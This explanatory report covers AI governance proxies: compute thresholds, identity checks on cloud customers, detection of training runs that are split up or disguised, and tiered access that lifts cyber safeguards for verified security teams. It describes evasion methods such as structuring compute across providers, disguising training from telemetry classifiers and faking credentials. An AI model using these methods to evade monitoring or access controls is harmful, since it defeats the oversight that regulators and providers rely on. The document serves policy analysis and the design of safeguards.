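Heim and Koessler argue for using compute as a first filter partly because it can be measured cheaply and early. They add that the proxy is hard to game. An AI developer that uses less compute to stay below a threshold will, with the same methods and data, get a less capable and therefore less dangerous model.

Training compute also correlates with a developer's resources. By Heim and Koessler's figures, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, more than most university groups and small companies can afford. They point to similar filters in other fields, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

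Outsiders could in principle verify a model's training compute, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the existing regimes has an independent technical means of confirming the compute that developers report or finding runs they do not disclose. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protecting employees who report violations. Records from cloud companies would also help, although they are harder to interpret when a developer splits a job between several providers.

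### How well compute predicts danger

The argument for using training compute to estimate a model's risk is that more compute improves the model's predictions, better predictions tend to make it more capable, and greater capability tends to make it more dangerous. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these links is imperfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

Suppose the three links in such a chain have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If all the relationships are linear and each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and danger is the product of the three, about 0.43. Differences in compute would then account for only about 19% of the variation in danger.

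The first link has the best evidence. Among 231 language models, those trained with more compute generally predicted text better. Erben and colleagues report that compute is less closely related to average performance across many tasks, and does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. In one experiment, fine-tuning raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% using about 2% of the original training compute. This complicates the use of compute as a safety threshold, because skill in attacking computer networks is also a specific ability and might improve with a similarly small amount of specialised training.

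Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024, which Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises. She argued that better data, new designs and improvements after pre-training can all make a model more capable with little extra compute, and that a model's danger also depends on who uses it and for what. Cohere sells AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the rules.

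One of Hooker's examples is that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with 22 times as many parameters. By the standard formula, Falcon took only about five times as much training compute, because it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. The example still supports Hooker's point, since Llama came out seven months later and performed better with less compute. But both models were well below 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison doesn't show that a threshold at that level would have missed one of the most capable models of the time.

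Cohere also argued that the thresholds would leave present risks unexamined because no existing model was likely to meet them. That objection became outdated the same month, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

The stronger evidence concerns *reasoning training*, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed it in 2025 with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. OpenAI's o1 later scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o and added less than 10% to its training compute, though OpenAI has not confirmed either point. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have improved the scores very little.

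DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reasoning training, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Adding up training operations counts both stages equally, although those in reasoning training did far more for this skill.

Developers can also improve a small model by training it to imitate a larger one, a method called *distillation*. The small model benefits from the larger one's training, but most rules count only the compute used on the small model. A model may also become more capable after release if it can search the web, run programs or spend longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that requires 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one attempt, but perhaps only 10^24 when it can make many attempts. An estimate made before training cannot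 account for how people will later run the model.

These findings make compute a less reliable measure of exactly how capable a model is, but they are less of a problem for using it to sort models roughly. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in models whose developers spend the most on compute, though it warns that this could change if the operations regulators count account for less and less of what produces those capabilities.

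### How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated

Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the amount falls by a factor of r each year, the time for a tenfold fall is

t = ln 10 / ln r

If the compute required for a capability falls threefold each year, a tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years, compared with about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold each year. The table applies each rate to a capability that initially requires 10^25 FLOP.

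| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The EU's threshold dates from 2023, so the last column roughly describes 2026. At the fastest rate, training a model with the original capability would by then take less compute than even the lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

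Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Ho and colleagues (2024), cited by Erben and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given quality of text prediction halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, or yearly factors of about 5.3 down to 1.8. A factor of 6 is just outside that range, but their data end in 2023, before reasoning training became common. They also measured only text prediction, and the compute needed for dangerous skills may fall at a different rate.

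Measuring the rate of progress for the largest models would take many expensive training runs. Erben and colleagues add that progress tends to come in sudden breakthroughs, so a yearly average may be a poor guide to the next two years.

Meanwhile, spending on the largest training runs grew so fast that their compute rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced, while models with the capabilities that originally worried lawmakers can increasingly stay below it.

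### Testing the models above the threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but reply that the threshold should only start an investigation. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that regulators test every model above a threshold for dangerous capabilities and restrict only the models that prove dangerous. Heim and Koessler would also allow some precautions during the tests.

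This is the worked example's review of refusals, applied to models. It corrects mistakes about harmless large models but not about dangerous small ones.

The alternative to a compute threshold is to test every model. Counting a model's training operations costs almost nothing, because developers already track their spending on chips. A serious capability evaluation requires specialists, computing time and often further training to reveal the model's full abilities. Transformer argues that requiring such evaluations for every new model would ruin many start-ups and produce thousands of unnecessary tests.

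Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a reliable evaluation costs $500,000 per model. A compute threshold selects 50 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. Testing those 50 costs $25 million, while testing all 1,000 costs $500 million. The extra $475 million finds two more dangerous models, so it is worth spending only if they would otherwise do more than about $240 million of harm each, on average. If training methods improve and the threshold still selects 50 models but only four of the dangerous ones, testing everything finds six more, and the break-even harm falls to about $79 million per model. The case for using a threshold to choose which models to test therefore weakens as training methods improve, although $79 million is still a lot of harm for an average dangerous model.

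Evaluations are also sometimes wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said in October 2026 that advanced models were becoming harder to assess and that evaluators needed great expertise and enough time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A developer that knows the test may prepare its model for it. The US government keeps its benchmark for cyber capabilities classified, which makes such preparation harder.

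### How many models to catch

The number of models a regulator can examine is limited by its staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If each model took three people three months and the whole unit did nothing else, it could evaluate 48 models a year.

It is unclear how that compares with the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months. The Commission has requested safety information more selectively. Virkkunen said it had sent requests to about 10 companies with the most advanced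 models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, the figure in the American laws, and reviewing it twice a year. They think compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 includes older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change, although the Act requires it to update the threshold when necessary.

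Another proposal is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. This keeps the number of covered models manageable, but models with dangerous capabilities fall below the threshold faster. Suppose that each year the largest run grows fourfold and the compute needed for a particular dangerous capability falls by a factor of three. If training a model with that capability takes exactly the threshold amount this year, it could take a twelfth of the threshold next year, compared with a third if the threshold were fixed.

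Whether this matters depends on what the regulator wants to find. If it wants early warning of new dangers, it should follow the largest models and raise the threshold as they grow. If it wants to examine every model that could help make a biological weapon, it would have to keep lowering the threshold, and its staff would soon have more harmless models to test than they could handle. Erben and colleagues favour the first aim and would lower the threshold only as a last resort. Regulators would then need another way to deal with smaller models once a larger one had proved dangerous.

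## Identity checks on cloud computing customers

Compute thresholds mostly rely on developers to report their own training runs. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already measure each customer's use to bill for it. Researchers have therefore proposed that these companies verify the identities of their largest customers and report some of them to the government. A customer's registered identity and hours of chip use would serve as proxies for whether the customer is dangerous or is training a model that regulators should know about.

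### Which customers the checks would cover

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers who use more than a certain number of operations. They suggested an initial threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. By one estimate, that training cost $50 million. Only a handful of customers would have reached the threshold at the time. Providers would monitor usage and complete the check before a customer crossed it.

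A provider can estimate a customer's total compute from the customer's bills. For example, a customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 116 days can run at most about 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. If the provider counts chip-hours without allowing for chips that run below full speed, it will overestimate training compute and check some customers before they reach the threshold.

For each customer above the threshold, the provider would record:

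- the company's name, registration, address and directors
- the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it
- the general purpose of the computing, and anyone to whom the customer sublets it
- whether the provider supplied or refused the computing.

Providers would keep most of these records themselves and report to the government only customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those on a US blacklist or with unclear funding sources. Egan and Heim also suggest that providers report requests for much more computing power than the most advanced models typically need. This would flag an honest company that was ahead of its rivals, but the government would want early notice of such a company anyway.

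*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud providers four roles: securing AI systems against theft and attack, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. The paper argues that providers can determine how much computing a job used, and probably whether it was training a model or running a finished one, without reading the customer's code or data. Providers can't currently tell what data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

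Heim and colleagues would also apply the scheme to companies that use their own data centres. Otherwise, an AI developer could avoid it by not counting itself as a customer. Many of the most advanced developers own their data centres or work closely with a company that does, so companies would be running some of the most important checks on themselves.

### Metering and cutting off access

A cloud company keeps its chips and meters their use, so it can admit a customer after a fairly cheap check and cut the customer off later if admitting them was a mistake.

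A company might rent 1,000 chips for ten days before the provider discovers that it is a front for a blacklisted buyer and cuts off its access. By then the company has used at most 240,000 chip-hours. If it had bought the chips, it could have used almost 8.8 million chip-hours a year for as long as they lasted. But the provider can't recover a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded, so cutting off access is most useful against long jobs.

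This flexibility is one reason Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. They preferred to monitor large users and refuse specific companies, partly because a ban could take business from American providers and encourage China to develop its own supply.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The identity checks would have applied to foreign customers of any size, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to check only the largest. Providers would also have had to collect enough information from every customer to tell which ones were foreign. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the record-keeping to American customers who used very large amounts of computing, because safety risks can also arise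 in the United States.

The training reports were based on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The identity checks were also based on an earlier order, from January 2021, so the revocation did not by itself end them. But the department does not appear to have issued a final rule by November 2026, and a proposed rule is not binding.

### Remote access to controlled chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips rented them in other countries. A US rule of October 2023 restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether the restriction covered renting out the chips' computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced AI chips.

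The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) apply export controls to the remote use of American technology. The bill covers items whose use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

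The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports giving BIS this authority but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

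Without waiting for the Senate, BIS has used American export rules to bring in a form of KYC check for foreign data centres. To enforce the limit of 12 million TPP on remote access in its November 2026 rule, it expects exporters to keep records of how each data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The checks are mainly meant to find Chinese customers rather than dangerous models.

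The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Centres that were already serving them above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work, to stop operators from staying below the limit by spreading customers over several sites.

The limit of 12 million TPP restricts computing speed, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold is a total number of operations. At 40% of peak speed, chips totaling 12 million TPP would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The November rule therefore covers much smaller users than Egan and Heim intended to cover. Such a low limit is easier to justify if the aim is also to restrict running finished models.

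BIS's authority for this rule is disputed. According to WilmerHale, BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and it had supported the bill in Congress, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Senator McCormick's office (2025) also said, in a statement supporting the bill, that BIS had no authority to require a licence for such access. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data-centre deals contestable.

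### Structuring in banking and computing

In *compute structuring*, an AI developer divides a large computing job so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The equivalent in banking involves cash. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers make several smaller deposits instead, a practice called structuring that is now a crime in itself.

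The history of the banking rule suggests that customers may not start gaming a test until a government enforces it. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirement between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports and evasion by customers both increased sharply. A voluntary trial of KYC checks for computing could therefore make the checks look more reliable than they would be under enforcement.

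A bank can look through millions of deposits for a cluster just below $10,000, but there are far too few large training runs for the same method to work well in computing. A developer may also have an innocent reason to split a job, such as a shortage of chips at its usual provider. Checking whether separate jobs belong together and adding up their compute is more useful.

### Adding up a customer's jobs

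Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to detect large training runs that have been split into smaller jobs to avoid a reporting threshold. Each provider would first record which chips a job used, how long it ran, how fast the chips exchanged data and how much data went in and out, then classify the job as training, possible training or something else. If the reporting threshold were 10^26 operations, this first step might use a size limit of 10^24, so that smaller parts of a large run would also attract attention.

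The next step is to add up all of each customer's possible training jobs, whether they ran one after another or at the same time with data passing between them. Three jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations at three providers would each fall below 10^26 but total 1.2 × 10^26. An inspector would then find out whether they were parts of one training run.

No single provider would notice this, so providers would have to share information on large jobs with each other or with a central regulator. They could replace a customer's name with a code, but all providers would need to use the same code for a given customer. If a developer rented through two subsidiaries, the identity checks would have to trace both to the same owner.

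Seferis and Fist reach their conclusion by analysing cases, and they did not test the method on real cloud customers. It rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of the most advanced models.
- These companies can record the necessary figures without seeing customers' code or data.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs.
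- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

According to Seferis and Fist, providers already collect most of the technical data, but sharing it is only partly in place and would require cooperation between countries. The assumption about the number of providers is plausible for the largest training runs, but not for a threshold as low as 750 H100s, because many more companies can supply that much computing. As for the time limit, Seferis and Fist do not try to stop a developer willing to take three years or more, because its model would probably be outdated by then.

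They say the method would fail if it became possible to train the most advanced models at separate sites with almost no communication between them. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the cluster-size thresholds proposed so far are not enough on their own, and recommends registering clusters by memory as well as computing power.

### Recognising training from a chip's readings

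Adding up training jobs requires recognising them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program could recognise them from *telemetry*, the readings a chip provides about its own operation. Once a second, they recorded nine of these readings, including temperature, power and memory use. The readings don't reveal the customer's data or code, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the chip.

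The two researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training jobs, 352 ran trained models, and 185 did other work, such as video rendering or scientific simulation. In 421 of the training jobs, they tried to disguise what the chip was doing.

The program classified readings in 30-second segments with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Training is hard to hide partly because it takes about three times as much computation as running a model on the same amount of text, and so uses more energy.

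Rahman and Tajdari also took turns improving the disguises and the program. The program averaged 95.2% accuracy against new types of disguise when their designer had not studied it. When the designer had studied an earlier version, the improved program detected between 43% and 87% of the new disguises. Colombia's poverty score was also easier to game for people who knew how it worked.

The experiments used at most eight chips at once, whereas the largest training runs use many thousands. The results also assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud company controls its own machines and can usually rely on their readings, but a government that wanted to monitor the company would need hardware that the company couldn't tamper with. Recognising that a chip is training a model doesn't show that the model is dangerous, or even large.

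### How many honest customers would be flagged

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce many false alarms at a large provider, because it has many honest customers. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom ten are secretly training large models and the rest only run finished models or do other work. If the program judged each customer once with the accuracy found in the study, it would flag about ten secret trainers and about 306 honest customers, so only about 3% of the flagged customers would be secretly training large models.

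The study's rate applies to 30-second periods, though, and a provider would watch for longer. If the program's errors were independent across the 120 periods in an hour, about 98% of honest customers would get at least one false alarm each hour. The provider could avoid nearly all of these false alarms by acting only if more than half the periods in an hour looked like training, because independent errors would almost never produce that result.

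The errors are probably not independent, because a given simulation might use power much like training does for its whole run. If the errors always affected the same 3.06% of customers, the provider would still flag about 306 customers however long it watched. The number for a real provider is probably between these extremes.

Checking size first would help. If only 50 of the honest customers rent enough chips to train a large model, the program would wrongly flag one or two of them, even if its errors were completely consistent, and staff could easily review those. The provider would still have to add up each customer's jobs before applying the size limit, or it might miss a large training run split into parts.

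### Privacy, cost and customers moving abroad

In response to concerns about trade secrets, Egan and Heim point out that providers already know how many chip-hours each customer buys, so a check based on that number need not reveal code or data. But a provider that doesn't see the code or data can't easily verify what a customer says it is using the computing for. Some cloud companies offer services that make it technically impossible for them to see customers' data.

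Identity checks are more intrusive because a provider would have to store the home addresses and birth dates of company owners. Sharing reports could also let a competitor guess which company a report describes, even if a code replaced its name, because so few companies carry out the largest training runs. Sending reports to a central regulator would be safer than sending them to rival providers. Egan and Heim also note that US competition law may restrict what providers can tell each other, and recommend that the government publish guidance on this.

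Critics of KYC checks in banking point to their expense. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that complying with financial crime rules cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. They expect a much smaller burden for computing because their high threshold would affect few customers and mainly large, wealthy providers.

The burden of identity checks depends largely on the threshold. At $3 an hour, renting 750 H100s for a year costs about $20 million, so even a $10,000 investigation would add only 0.05%. Someone who rents one chip for four hours pays $12, and a $5 identity check would add more than 40% to the provider's costs if they never came back. The rule proposed in January 2024 covered small foreign customers, so its burden would have been harder to justify. Small providers would also have to spread the cost of compliance staff over fewer customers.

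Strict checks may also lead customers to move abroad. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it. The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia shows how quickly business can move when rules differ. The share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore billing addresses rose from 8% to 22% after US export controls took effect, according to a JPMorgan report cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Billing addresses do not show where customers used the chips, so this is only weak evidence of how much computing moved.

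Egan and Heim reply that the United States has influence over foreign providers because of its position in the chip supply chain. BIS used this influence in November 2026 by attaching conditions to the chips themselves, wherever the data centre is. Customers can avoid the rule only by using chips that American law does not cover, and the Chinese alternatives are slower and use more power. That may change as Chinese chipmakers improve.

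Nvidia has also indicated that it will apply its own test and not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese customers, according to ABP Live. A percentage is easy to state in a contract but is a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese companies receive. A provider with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and pass, while one with 1,000 chips would fail if it rented them 501. The BIS limit handles these cases better because it counts total computing power.

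The case for checking only very large customers is fairly strong, because the provider already has most of the data and the checks cost little compared with the customer's bill. The amount of harm the checks would prevent is less certain. Egan and Heim accept that the checks would miss dangerous models that need little computing. No provider has published results from a scheme like theirs, and nobody knows how many training runs go unreported or how many customers are dangerous.

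## Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for verified security professionals

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme that verifies security professionals and then relaxes some of the model's safeguards for them. Unlike a cloud company, they can read every request to their models, but a defender and an attacker may send identical requests, so they also consider who is asking.

Verification removes only some safeguards. According to Anthropic's July 2026 help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the company blocked activities with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, even for verified users. It also blocked dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building attack tools, but verified users could have those blocks lifted. Wrongly verifying someone therefore does less harm than it would if verification removed every safeguard.

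The default blocks also stop honest people. Many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### From invited partners to open applications

Anthropic at first chose the users itself. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations joined the original 50 or so in June. The newcomers came from more than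 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations.

The partners all had code that could cause a catastrophe if it were successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures how much good a partner could do with the model (B in the expected-loss formula), but provides little evidence of intent. That was reasonable for such a small group, since few people would suspect a partner such as Apple of planning an attack. The more realistic danger was that an intruder or a rogue employee would use a partner's access, and Anthropic required the June partners to meet its security requirements before they got the model.

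The benefit seems to have been large. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains that the figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, with 33 reports in total. That is about 3,900 per report. If one in a hundred would otherwise have cost its owner $10,000, the benefit per report would be $390,000, far more than the $2,000 assumed for an average honest applicant in the worked example.

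However, nobody has compared this total with what the partners would have found using other tools. Finding flaws also protects people only once the flaws are fixed, and Anthropic wrote in June that checking, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities had become the bottleneck. Fewer than half of the partners in the survey reported how many flaws they had patched.

Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, too many for it to choose by hand. Security teams could already apply for reduced safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models through a second scheme, the original Cyber Verification Program. On 6 October Anthropic combined this scheme with Glasswing and kept the Cyber Verification Program name. Glasswing members moved to the top tier without a new review for the models they already used,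 according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

All three tiers include the same Claude models but differ in what the safeguards block. The table lists the requirements in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as of early December. An API key is a password that lets a program use the model, and multi-factor authentication means signing in with another proof of identity as well as a password.

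| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Also authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence | Photo ID, business details for an organisation, description of the work | Also professional evidence, which depends on the type of applicant | Also authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
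| Attested security controls | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, the same key rule, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

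Anthropic's tiers depend on the kind of work an applicant does, rather than the amount of use, which determines tiers in the supercomputer schemes. Anthropic reviews each applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government.

The user caps matter because Anthropic verifies the organisation and the applicant, but leaves it to the organisation to add suitable colleagues. If each user has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model or losing control of their account, the chance that at least one does so is about 2.5% with 25 users and 7% with 75, and would be about 63% with 1,000.

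Anthropic has changed its target time for reviewing applications several times. In July, when the programme had only one level of access, the target was two business days. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave seven business days for every application. By December, defenders could again expect an answer in two days, while Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. Separating the tiers probably helped speed up reviews for defenders, since applications for malware analysis no longer had to wait behind those for exploit development.

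### What the evidence costs to obtain and to fake

An established security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with any one of four credentials in its own name: a recent credit for finding a vulnerability listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws; authority to assign CVE numbers; a testing accreditation; or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

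A smaller firm that has none of these must supply a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, recognised certifications for at least two testers, and a recent client reference or redacted document, such as a test report. A company's in-house team must prove that the company runs a serious security programme and show the team's own skill through certifications, public work or a redacted report.

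The following ratings are rough judgements, because Anthropic publishes no data on forged applications.

| Proxy | Cost to an honest applicant | Difficulty of faking it |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID | A few minutes | Moderate, since document checks accept some fakes |
| Business registration at least a year old | A small fee and up to a year's wait | Hard to backdate in a public register, but a patient attacker can simply wait |
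| Testers' certifications | Weeks or months of study, unless the staff already hold them | High if the issuer keeps a public directory |
| Credited vulnerability | Finding and reporting a real flaw | High, because the public record names the finder |
| Accreditation | An outside assessment of the whole firm | Very high |
| Redacted report | Little for a working tester whose client agrees | Low, because redaction removes details that a reviewer could check |

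Hardt and colleagues' model suggests that people who game a rule will choose the easiest route it leaves open. The redacted report is the weakest item here, and Anthropic does not accept it alone. An in-house team that submits one also needs evidence such as a current security certificate for the company or at least a year of running a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws.

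Asking for several items together is harder on honest small firms. If such a firm has a 90% chance of being able to produce each of the four items, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 66% chance of being able to produce all four. An established firm with a single accreditation doesn't face this problem.

Most of the professional evidence shows skill rather than good intentions. A certified tester may also be a criminal with above-average skill. Requiring skill can still reduce harm, because unskilled attackers may gain the most from a model's help.

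AI has also made one of these proofs cheaper. In the TechCrunch article *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, a start-up's technology chief and a security hobbyist, pointed an OpenAI model at code where he had once found a bug. Within two hours, the model found a severe flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploitable flaws, so each may have cost him about $1,000.

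A credited vulnerability is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it was a few years ago. Reporting one still does some good, because the software's maintainers can fix the flaw, as they did with the one Justicz reported. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, an applicant who finds and reports a flaw just to qualify has made a real improvement to the software, though not necessarily to their own character.

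### What Anthropic checks and what applicants attest

Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification body's directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence has to match the applicant's. For identity checks, it wants a physical document rather than a photocopy and may ask for a live selfie.

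In its instructions, Anthropic asks applicants only to attest to their security controls, including background checks on staff, although Help Net Security reported that applicants must prove they have them. In-house and government teams also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Anthropic can enforce some of these promises through its software. In its developer console, a workspace with the wrong settings stays inactive until the organisation corrects them. An organisation that exceeds its user cap loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Anthropic cannot use the software to check background screening or permission from a system's owner.

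The technical controls mainly protect against someone stealing an honest member's account. They are more than proxies for this purpose, because a company that adopts phishing-resistant sign-in to qualify becomes harder to impersonate. Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant sign-in for Defense Access from 15 December 2026.

### What each tier lets a user do

In October, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. For each level of access, the company applied the matching safeguards and ran 50 trials, with five attempts at each of ten challenges.

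| Level of access | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No membership | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Without membership, the safeguards stopped every trial at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the model succeeded in four of 50 trials, which were the only four in which nothing blocked it. This suggests that the safeguards, rather than a lack of ability, limited its success. With so few successes, however, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19% if the trials were independent. The uncertainty is greater than that because five attempts at the same challenge are likely to have similar results.

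The 34 successes with Red Team Access amount to 68%. According to ETV Bharat, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, the condition that represents Specialized Access. The Red Team safeguards therefore made no noticeable difference on this benchmark. They still block some extreme actions, such as deploying ransomware. But if a malicious firm obtained Red Team Access, Anthropic would have to rely mostly on monitoring to stop it from attacking ordinary companies.

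Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could share advanced cyber skills safely with more defenders. The results show that wrongly admitting someone to Defense Access matters much less than wrongly admitting them to Red Team Access. If harm were proportional to the number of trials completed, the second mistake would be eight or nine times as bad, which would justify a much more expensive review.

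The benchmark measures what each tier can do, but not whether Anthropic admitted the right applicants to each one. A criminal with Red Team Access would get the same 34 successes as an honest tester. It also doesn't measure how often the Defense safeguards interrupt legitimate work such as malware analysis, because the challenges are simulated attacks that this tier is supposed to restrict.

### No published error rates

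Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rate of false admissions or false refusals for its programme. In July, Anthropic wrote that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered an appeal form. Fernholz reports that OpenAI counts "thousands" of participants, but that count can't be used to work out how many people OpenAI turned away or how many participants are malicious.

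The companies could estimate their rate of false admissions by hiring testers to submit fake applications and counting how many succeed, much as the US government tested document checks with fake documents. They could estimate their rate of false refusals by thoroughly investigating a random sample of refused applicants. This would be safer than giving supercomputer time to a random sample of refused applicants, because the company would not have to admit anyone before the investigation was complete.

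### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

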